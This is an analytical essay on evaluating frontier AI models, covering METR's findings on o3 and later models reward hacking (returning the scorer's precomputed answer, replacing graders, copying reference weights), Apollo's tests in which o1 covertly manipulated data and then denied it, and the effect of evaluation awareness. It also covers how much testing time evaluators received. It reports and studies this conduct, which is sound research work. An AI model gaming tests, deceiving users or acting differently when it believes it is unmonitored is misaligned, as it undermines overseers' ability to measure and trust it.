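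On RE-Bench, o3 scored below some other models, which puzzled readers who had just seen it set a time horizon record. A reply in the forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* pointed out that the RE-Bench result came from only five tasks, while the time horizon came from almost 200. Another noted that o3 and o4-mini had solved some tasks of more than four hours that no earlier model had done well on. Cheating may also explain part of the gap, because o3 cheated far more often on RE-Bench and METR gave a score of zero to every run where it caught the model succeeding by cheating.

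### Returning an answer the scorer had already worked out

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics processor. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, then ran o3's program, timed it and checked that its answer matched. o3 wrote a program that searched the running scoring code for the correct answer and returned it. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. It therefore produced the right answer almost instantly without doing the calculation.

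METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes other cases. In one, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so its output would match any answer. In another, it replaced the grader with a version that always awarded full marks. Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of this behavior. After o3 proposed one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intent, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were acceptable.

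METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting weights almost the same as those of a reference model. An agent can skip the training by copying the reference weights. METR measured these rates on an earlier version of o3 and saw similar behaviour in the released one.

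One likely reason for the difference is that agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit, and seeing it may have led them to try. METR also mentioned that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that it had used different scaffolds.

### How much cheating did METR miss?

On RE-Bench, METR inspected runs with suspiciously high scores and found cheating in three families of tasks. It then read every run in those families and found many more attempts to cheat, most of which had failed and so had not produced suspicious scores.

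HCAST scores can't go above 1, so they don't show whether o3 succeeded by cheating. For HCAST tasks, METR had a language model read o3's output and flag suspicious runs, which people then checked. METR called this monitor crude.

METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases. The monitor found two more, and the check for high scores found one more. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, we can estimate the total the way ecologists estimate a population of animals from two rounds of trapping:

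total ≈ (4 × 3) / 2 = 6

The two methods found 4 and 3 cases, and 2 of these were found by both. The monitor would then have caught about two thirds of the cases, though the counts are so small that this is only a rough estimate. If the monitor also missed a third of o3's cheating on HCAST, the true rate there was still only about 1%.

In some cases, METR had to decide what counted as cheating. In one programming task, o3 often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, although there were no answers to read. Another task allows the agent to use only a few basic mathematical operations. METR left this task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether models were breaking the rule to score higher or had just forgotten it.

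### Three ways to count a run

OpenAI's summary reports that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of a task about speeding up a graphics processor operation. To use invented scores, suppose the five tampered runs each recorded a 2 and the other 19 averaged 0.4. The average for the task would be about 0.73 if METR kept the tampered scores, 0.4 if it excluded those runs, and 0.32 if it counted them as zero.

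| Treatment of the five runs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0.32 |
| Remove them | 0.40 |
| Accept the recorded scores | 0.73 |

On tasks that an agent passes or fails, all three choices fit one formula. Let n be the number of runs, s the number of honest successes, and c the number of runs that passed by cheating. Let r be the share of those c runs in which the model would have succeeded if it had worked honestly. Then

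success rate = (s + c · r) / n

Each way of scoring the cheating runs relies on a guess about r, the fraction of them in which the model could have succeeded without cheating. If METR counts these runs as failures, it assumes that r is 0, and if it counts them as successes, it assumes that r is 1. If it removes them, it assumes that r is s / (n − c), the success rate in the remaining runs.

Setting r to 0 probably underestimates a model's ability, since the model may take a shortcut on a task it could have finished properly. But it is a sensible way to measure useful work, because a user who asks for a faster program gets nothing from one that copies the answer. It also keeps the comparison with people fair. METR paid people for good scores on the same tasks and knew of only one case of someone cheating the way the models did, though people occasionally cheated in other ways, such as starting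 their clock late.

Setting r to 1 makes the most sense where exploiting a badly protected system is close to the skill being tested, as when o1-preview got around the broken hacking challenge. For a task about writing fast code, setting r to 1 gives the model credit for a different skill.

Removing the runs with cheating assumes that a model is just as likely to cheat on a run it could have passed as on one it would have failed. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. On the task where o3 cheated every time, removal leaves no runs, so the task drops out of the average.

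The choice of how to count cheating runs could change o3's average success rate on HCAST by at most 0.7 percentage points, or about one point if the monitor missed a third of the cases. o3's time horizon was based mostly on tasks like these, so cheating is unlikely to have changed the estimate of an hour and a half by much, unless the few affected runs were on the longest tasks. METR's RE-Bench scores for o3 are a much less reliable measure of ability.

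### Could testers get an honest attempt?

The direct way to estimate r is to get the model to do the task properly. METR tried four extra instructions in the prompt for the training-script task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

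A software engineer on an AI safety course later repeated the experiment with METR's published version of the task. A language model judged the runs and marked all ten in the first set as cheating. The result did not change when the engineer told o3 not to copy the reference model, used a longer, clearer prompt, or used a casual one written as if to a colleague. But when the engineer added a sentence warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs and tried real ways to speed up the script in the other seven.

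If the warning had no effect, a gap as large as ten against three would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. But the engineer tried several prompts, which makes one lucky result more likely, and relied on an automatic judge. A larger trial would be worth running, because testers need the scores of honest runs like those seven to estimate r.

Other researchers ran five models through adapted versions of such tasks and also found that o3 was the most prone to cheating, followed by o1-preview. Separate experiments suggest that reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit loopholes, while letting a model reason for longer increases it only slightly. If so, testers should expect cheating more often from reasoning models than from the models their tasks were built for.

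### Was the cheating easy to see?

In 2025, METR considered o3's cheating fairly harmless in practice, because o3 described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways when anyone tried to use them. o3 gave these descriptions in its output and even in code comments. In one comment, it wrote that the program would return the scorer's answer if it could find that answer.

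METR found the same openness in o3's chain of thought. It built a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. The flagged reasoning was terse and often not in full sentences, but it closely matched o3's visible output.

METR could judge only the cheating it had found, and obvious cheating is easier to find. It acknowledged that it might have missed a good deal. It also warned that a developer who penalises every cheat it detects may train the model to cheat in ways the detector misses. If a later model stopped cheating openly, METR would therefore want to look harder before concluding that it had stopped cheating altogether.

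Cheating raises a model's score above its actual ability, but o3's behaviour also made METR consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides some of its ability. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's output, but did not think the output would necessarily reveal it.

### The same choice with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

A year later, how METR treated cheating could decide which model appeared to be ahead. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its list of time horizons in April 2026. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports a horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was well behind it under the first method and slightly ahead under the second. Smith's figures are second-hand, and the article wrongly describes the time horizon as how long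 a model can work unattended.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in all three ways.

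| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Remove the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The estimates differ so much partly because the time horizon changes proportionally much more than the success rate on long tasks. Under the simplified formula h / (h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the task length, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed on 41% of 16-hour tasks. With a horizon of 71 hours it would succeed on 82%, and with 270 hours on 94%. The horizon therefore grows 24-fold when the success rate slightly more than doubles. METR runs each task only six times, so if a model cheats in all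 six runs of a long task, removing those runs also removes one of the few tasks that could narrow the range.

The standard estimate put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some reason to prefer this estimate to the one that removes the cheating runs. The report, which covers the most capable internal models at four companies, found that agents routinely overstepped their limits or acted deceptively on hard tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol behaved the same way, it cheated most on the tasks where it was least likely to succeed honestly, and r was low.

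METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The cheating therefore made METR more dependent on the developer's own results. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

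### Running out of long tasks

When METR published o3's results in April 2025, a commenter calculated that if the time horizon kept doubling every three and a half months, it would grow from an hour and a half to 16 hours in about a year, and HCAST could then no longer measure it. The forecast was close. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

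METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but by February it was describing the new version as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks the model usually solves and others it usually fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Because that range is so wide, GPT-5.4's place relative to Opus 4.6 was uncertain however METR counted the cheating.

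In a note on its methods that March, METR (2026) wrote that the suite had about 230 tasks and that none took people more than 30 hours. The 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore extends the curve to nine times that length. METR's logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A few such failures make the slope shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to this curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% (from 12 hours to about 8, for example) and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

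Adding longer tasks is an obvious remedy, but it is hard to do. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained, so self-contained tests resemble real work less as they get longer. It suggests cheaper ways to measure difficulty, such as having AI judges estimate how long a task would take a person. Some very long tasks do have clear answers. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. By mid-2026, agents could complete versions of this task that would take people weeks.

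METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

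People score tests like the first of these, so an agent can't pass them by finding the answer in the scoring code. But people are slower than automated scoring, they disagree, and a model can learn to impress them without doing good work. METR made that last point in 2025, warning that something like reward hacking could appear wherever training rewards a model for convincing a judge.

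## What could Apollo Research conclude without reading the models' reasoning?

METR could recognise much of o3's cheating because o3 described it openly. Apollo Research was looking for behaviour that a model hides, and it could not read o1's chain of thought, where a plan to deceive would be most likely to show. By comparing o1's behaviour in different situations, Apollo found good evidence that o1 sometimes altered data to suit its own goal and nearly always denied it afterwards. Apollo could not establish how often o1 considered altering data but decided against it, or how often o1 suspected it was being tested.

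### A goal that conflicts with the developer's

In the o1 tests, scheming meant covertly pursuing goals that the model's developers or users did not share. In *Emergency Pod*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Apollo's Alexander Meinke explained that to scheme, a model must have a consistent goal, know that people want something else and could stop it, and work out that hiding its aims is the best strategy. Apollo supplied the first two and tested only the third. It calls scheming in this setup in-context scheming, and expected it to be much easier than scheming for a goal a model picked up in training.

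At the start of a run, o1 receives a goal, such as making public transport more efficient. The strong version of the instructions adds that nothing else matters. o1 then gets an ordinary task. While doing it, o1 finds clear evidence that its developer or user wants something different. It can adopt their goal, pursue its original goal openly, or pursue its original goal covertly. Only the last counts as scheming. If o1 schemes, Apollo asks a follow-up question to see whether it will admit what it did.

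In one test, o1 had to rank suppliers by a company's scoring rules, while its own goal favoured different suppliers. OpenAI published the results in the o1 system card.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly manipulated the data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |
| Deceived the user when asked afterwards | n/a | 71% | 99% | 95% |

In two tests of more drastic actions, o1's rates with strong instructions were 5% and 2%. The follow-up question about the ranking was only whether the user should know anything about how o1 had produced it. A model can fail that test by not mentioning what it did, though OpenAI reported that o1 denied its actions or made up explanations.

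### Could the changes have been mistakes?

Language models often get data wrong, so a false figure does not prove intent. Meinke gave two reasons for thinking o1's changes were deliberate, both based on its behaviour alone. First, about 95% of the faulty rankings favoured o1's own goal. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of at least 19 out of 20 favouring that goal would be about 1 in 50,000. Second, the errors never appeared when Apollo gave o1 a goal that matched the user's.

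Apollo used a similar comparison to test whether o1 would behave well only until its release. It ran the same scenario twice. In one version, o1 read that its developers were still testing it and would deploy it only if it followed their goal. In the other, it read that they had already deployed it and could not monitor most of its decisions. o1 followed the developers' goal in the first version and its own in the second in 37% of scenarios. Suppose that a model ignored the difference and followed the developers' goal with probability p each time. It would produce this pattern with probability

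p · (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. With about 50 independent pairs of runs or more, 37% would be hard to put down to chance.

Even without access to o1's reasoning, these comparisons show that its behaviour depended on its goal and on what it read about monitoring, but they don't show why. o1 may have followed the developers' goal in order to be deployed, or because an email that makes deployment conditional on a goal reads more like an instruction to follow it.

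### What o1's summaries added

o1-preview had sometimes revealed its reasoning in its answers, but OpenAI had trained o1 to do this much less. Apollo therefore added a field to each tool call, labelled as the model's internal working memory, and o1 often filled it with a short phrase about why it was acting. By then o1 had finished its hidden chain of thought. The phrase was simply more output, and Apollo had no way to compare it with the reasoning.

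When o1 manipulated data, the summary of its reasoning almost always mentioned it. A stated plan that matches the action is decent evidence that the action was not an accident, even if the summary leaves out most of the reasoning. Evaluators can learn very little from a vague summary, and some of o1's were just the word "reasons". Apollo also could not see from the summaries what else o1 had considered. Meinke said that they often went straight to sabotage, but that o1 might have weighed the ethics at length beforehand. Apollo could read the reasoning of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and saw it go back and forth before acting.

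Asking for summaries might have affected the results too. o1 could see its earlier summaries as it worked, and these might have encouraged it to keep up the deception. However, in most cases it also denied its actions in runs without summaries.

OpenAI could read the chains of thought. It had GPT-4o look for deception in 102,443 responses by its o1 models to synthetic ChatGPT prompts, and GPT-4o flagged 180 of them (0.17%). In about half of these, the model had imagined a policy and withheld information to comply with it. OpenAI found no deliberate deception for any reason other than satisfying the user's request. This doesn't contradict Apollo's results, because ordinary prompts rarely contain the conflicts that Apollo built into its tests. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small validation set, but OpenAI did not say how many of the errors were missed deceptions, so it is unclear how much deception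 GPT-4o missed in the full set.

### Why Apollo thought a catastrophe unlikely

Apollo believed that o1's scheming was unlikely to lead to catastrophic outcomes, because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent. Apollo called this a subjective view and said that its tests were not designed to assess the risk directly.

The view is plausible for a model with a time horizon of about 39 minutes. But it assumes that o1 was not much better at agentic tasks than it appeared, and METR had declined to treat its own score for o1 as an upper bound.

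### Were the scenarios too contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The paper argues that when a model is instructed to pursue one goal and then learns of a conflicting one, its behaviour may only show how it handles contradictory instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then informed that another is better, might also waver between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous. The paper also points out that researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reaches its answer. That doubt applies even more to a summary written afterwards.

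OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the scenarios were not necessarily representative of typical use. The podcast's host countered that developers do put goals into a model's instructions, as Apollo did, and that some of those goals will conflict with what users want. The host argued that even if scheming were a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, a model with hundreds of millions of users would scheme against hundreds or thousands of them every day. This is a reason to monitor real use, but because the factor of a thousand is a guess, the host's figures shouldn't be treated as an estimate of what monitoring would find.

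The critique applies best to the results with strong instructions, since a model told that nothing else matters is partly doing as it was told. It applies less well to the data test, where o1 still manipulated the figures in 6% of runs without those instructions. The runs with matching goals were also the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted to see more often. And Apollo got almost the same results when it moved o1's goal from the developer's message to a user's message, so o1 was not simply obeying the more senior instruction. These runs are good evidence that o1 could scheme. But o1's goal came from the prompt in all of them, so they are a poor guide to how often it would scheme for a goal of its own.

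### Lower rates in o3, higher rates in an early Claude Opus 4

In April 2025, Apollo found that o3 schemed less than o1 but still sometimes deceived people. In one test, o3 promised a user not to use a particular tool and then used it. Apollo again thought scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, though o3 might do things such as mislead a user about a mistake and leave them with faulty code. OpenAI wrote that reading the model's internal reasoning might help to assess this further. Without access to that reasoning, Apollo could not tell whether o3 was less inclined to scheme than o1 or better at recognising the tests.

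In May 2025, Anthropic published much more alarming findings by Apollo on an early version of Claude Opus 4. This version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo judged that it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

Anthropic attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This readiness came partly from Anthropic accidentally leaving out a training dataset that dealt with such prompts. Anthropic also said that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal no matter what, and that artificial details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." made the absolute risk hard to judge. It still called the increase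 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly concerning. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but believed it would behave roughly like other models already in use.

Apollo later ran the tests on the released Opus 4 and reported the results in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. With weak prompts or no goal, the model schemed about half as often as the early version, though still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With strong instructions, the overall rate did not change significantly. This fits Anthropic's explanation poorly, because reducing excessive obedience should have made the most difference where the instructions were strongest. One possible reason is that Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, while many of Apollo's goals, such as promoting renewable energy, were harmless in themselves.

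By then Apollo was unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards the model would have. Apollo wrote that it would have been better to warn that everyday users were likely to experience some deception, and to recommend further investigation and safety training before deployment.

Apollo also became less confident about what its scores meant. It had intended the strong instructions to override a model's inclinations, so that the tests would measure only ability. But a model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no more capable of it than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may be less willing. Any rate above zero shows that a model can scheme in these settings, but the exact rate is much harder to interpret.

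### Did the models know that they were being tested?

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it otherwise would. In June 2025, Apollo Research found that models said in their reasoning that they were in a test, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of runs. It could not check this properly for OpenAI's reasoning models because their chains of thought were hidden. Some models noticed implausible dates and file sizes in the scenarios, which Apollo had to correct.

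Anthropic found possible signs of awareness of being tested in 5 of 414 test transcripts for Claude Opus 4, 7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts are based on what the models wrote, so they exclude tests that a model recognised without saying so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites separate work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify tests of its alignment, and often their purpose.

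A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo, published that September, measured how much o3's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. Apollo had limited access to o3's chain of thought for the project. The researchers counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They edited o3's reasoning and then let it continue. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such thoughts to other runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

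If a model recognises the test in a share a of its runs, the rate that an evaluator measures is roughly

a · (rate when aware) + (1 − a) · (rate when unaware)

With the first pair of figures for o3, a model that recognised half of its tests would score 18.7%, even though its rate when it suspected nothing would be 24.2%. Apollo could not estimate *a*, the share of tests recognised, for o1. o1's 19% for data manipulation could therefore understate how often it would manipulate data in a similar situation it believed was real.

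After o3 was trained not to scheme in the same study, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

Later work suggests that the problem is widespread. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier on the internal signals of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier could tell them apart more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against reading too much into such results, since a system can sort two kinds of text without knowing that it is being tested. The experiment on o3 is better evidence because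 the thought of a test changed what the model did.

In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further work.

In that case, the model's awareness was at least visible in its reasoning. When Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview's internal signals, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Newer models can also control their visible reasoning better. When OpenAI instructed its models to alter their chains of thought, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can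 explain how it ‘thinks’*. An evaluator who can read such a model's reasoning still has to find out how much that reasoning leaves out.

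## How much time and access did outside evaluators get?

Like Apollo, METR had limited access. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it had one to three weeks with most of the models it tested for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it often tested an earlier checkpoint than the one released. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI gave METR more insight into its models' reasoning and training. But in 2026, outside evaluators still often had only about a week to test a model.

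### Who had which model, and for how long

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators had published. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the table below uses the developers' own system cards where they give a figure. A dash marks details missing from both.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version | Reasoning and background information |
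|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 14 days, 6 of them with o1-preview itself | Early version, then o1-preview | – |
| o1 | METR | – | Earlier checkpoint | No tool formats or other relevant training details |
| o1 | Apollo | – | – | No chain of thought, only short summaries by o1 |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | "Limited period" | Early version without all safeguards | – |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Some of OpenAI's internal results, with context |
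| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | – | Thinking visible to all users |
| o3 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | Some internal results, and later the reasoning from 25 selected cases |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo | – | Early version | No details of training or planned safeguards |

According to OpenAI, METR got an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. A commentator later said METR had ten days, but OpenAI's dates give 14 days in total and six with o1-preview.

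For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days, while miclchen quotes METR's figure of three weeks. Both figures could be right, since three weeks contain 15 working days. OpenAI also wrote that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and final release candidates, but METR's results came from earlier checkpoints. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4 among the models METR had evaluated but gives no testing period.

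OpenAI's outside red-teamers had more time. They used successive versions of o1-preview and o1-mini from early August to mid-September 2024, and versions of o1 from October to early December. These versions came from different stages of safety training, so some probably refused less than the released model. But red-teamers mostly look for problems by hand and don't produce scores to compare with a threshold.

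Evaluators measuring capabilities rarely got a model that didn't refuse requests. A METR staff member who had recommended giving evaluators such a model wrote that practical and economic reasons usually prevented it. US AISI and UK AISI tested a version of o1 that lacked some safeguards, but it may still have refused some requests, unlike a model trained to help with all of them.

A drawback of early access is that the model may change before release. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, tested a version of o3 in December 2024, four months before its release. It scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with close to the maximum. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model, so the released version might not score the same.

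### The dispute of April 2025

Five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper also reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

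METR's comments on o3 then seemed to confirm the story. TechCrunch quoted METR as saying it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds. METR added that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

When a reporter asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. This is a partial answer, because a company can set sensible thresholds and still give testers too little time to check whether a model has reached them.

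The published periods support part of the criticism, since a week with GPT-4.5 is short. However, they don't show that METR's time shrank, as it had 14 days with the first reasoning models and at least 15 with o3. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, but miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had the model. They were recruited to probe it and give feedback, much like the red-teamers who had o1 for about two months, so some of the contrast between months and days may come from comparing different kinds of testing. The newspaper's sources may also have known about tests that OpenAI never described in public.

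### What a short test leaves out

A careful evaluator has to do roughly the following with a new model:

1. Connect to the model and check that it responds at a normal speed.
2. Run some practice tasks and read the transcripts to find faults in the scaffold.
3. Fix the faults and run the practice tasks again.
4. Run the full set of tests, with several attempts per task.
5. Read the failed runs for spurious failures and the successful ones for cheating.
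6. Fix whatever this turns up and repeat the full run.
7. Give the developer the results early enough to affect the release.

Suppose that setting up and reporting take c days, and each round of running, reading and fixing takes r days. In T days, the evaluator can complete

(T − c) / r

rounds, ignoring any fraction. If c is 2 and r is 4 (invented but reasonable figures), six days allow one round, 14 days allow three and 28 days allow six. With only one round, the evaluator finds faults in the scaffold and fixes them, but has no time to measure how much the fixes raised the score. For METR's tests of o1-preview, that was the most important thing to know.

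Information from the developer can partly make up for limited time. If METR had known o1's tool formats, it could have skipped some of the work of diagnosing failed tool calls. Evaluators can also save time by checking the developer's own results, as METR did with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025 without training to reason at length. METR ran quick experiments using a scaffold it had optimised for o1, which may not have suited GPT-4.5. According to OpenAI (2025), the results put the model between GPT-4o and o1, in line with the internal scores OpenAI had shared. METR thought this kind of check was promising. It makes a large error less likely, but if both sets of tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities, their scores would agree and both be too low.

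Some evaluations can't be done in a week or two. Evaluators need time to recruit participants for human trials and grade the results, and to build new tests if a model recognises the existing ones. Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected new experiments to take a significant amount of time. It had received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

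Users have months to learn how to get the most out of a model. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover techniques for o1 that the institutes had missed. The institutes thought that longer tests with more resources and more agent designs would allow clearer conclusions. They also wanted to monitor models in realistic use after release, which more testing time before release can't replace.

### Is the period before release the wrong one to extend?

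METR had warned that a model could be stolen or misused by staff before its release, and more testing time just before release does not address that risk. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally in January, gives it to an evaluator in March and releases it in April. Two extra weeks of testing would improve the release decision in April. But if the evaluator found a dangerous ability, the company would already have been running the model for two months, perhaps without the security it needs.

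METR's *Response to Request for Information*, sent to the US government in March 2025, notes that holding up a harmless system delays its benefits, while a developer that learns late about a dangerous ability leaves it unsecured for longer. Testing earlier reduces both problems. According to OpenAI's summary of the o3 evaluation, METR's tests supported only limited assurances because they took place after training had finished. The summary suggested testing models during development, testing for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation.

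There is a strong case for testing models before internal use, but testing before release is still necessary. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, is a much bigger risk with hundreds of millions of users than with only a company's employees. An early test can also miss abilities that a model gains in the last weeks of training, as happened with o1-preview, whose hacking scores rose after its early test.

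### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. The evaluation took three weeks, about as long as the one for o3, but METR learned much more about GPT-5 than it had about o3.

METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR reported that this review exposed many cases of cheating and helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. With o3, METR could look for sandbagging only in the model's output.

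Reading a model's reasoning is much less useful if the developer has, even by accident, trained the model to hide its intentions there. An outsider can't easily tell whether this has happened, but the developer knows how it trained the model, so METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the scores and monitoring results weren't misleading.

METR still depended on OpenAI's honesty, and the public received less information than METR did. On the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its report: details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of GPT-5's reasoning, and some context about the preliminary results. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

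OpenAI says that more than 400 outside testers also spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each. As part of this work, two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before the release. Two weeks was enough to be useful because each flaw they found was a result in itself, whereas a low score on a capability test is much harder to interpret.

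### Testing periods after GPT-5

The three weeks for GPT-5 did not become the norm. miclchen lists the following periods for later models.

| Model | Evaluator | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week |
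| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The list includes only tests with a published length, so it may not be typical of the industry. An evaluator can also do more in a week if it has already tested a similar model and can reuse the scaffold, which METR could not do with o1-preview. Even so, three working days leave little time to repeat a full run.

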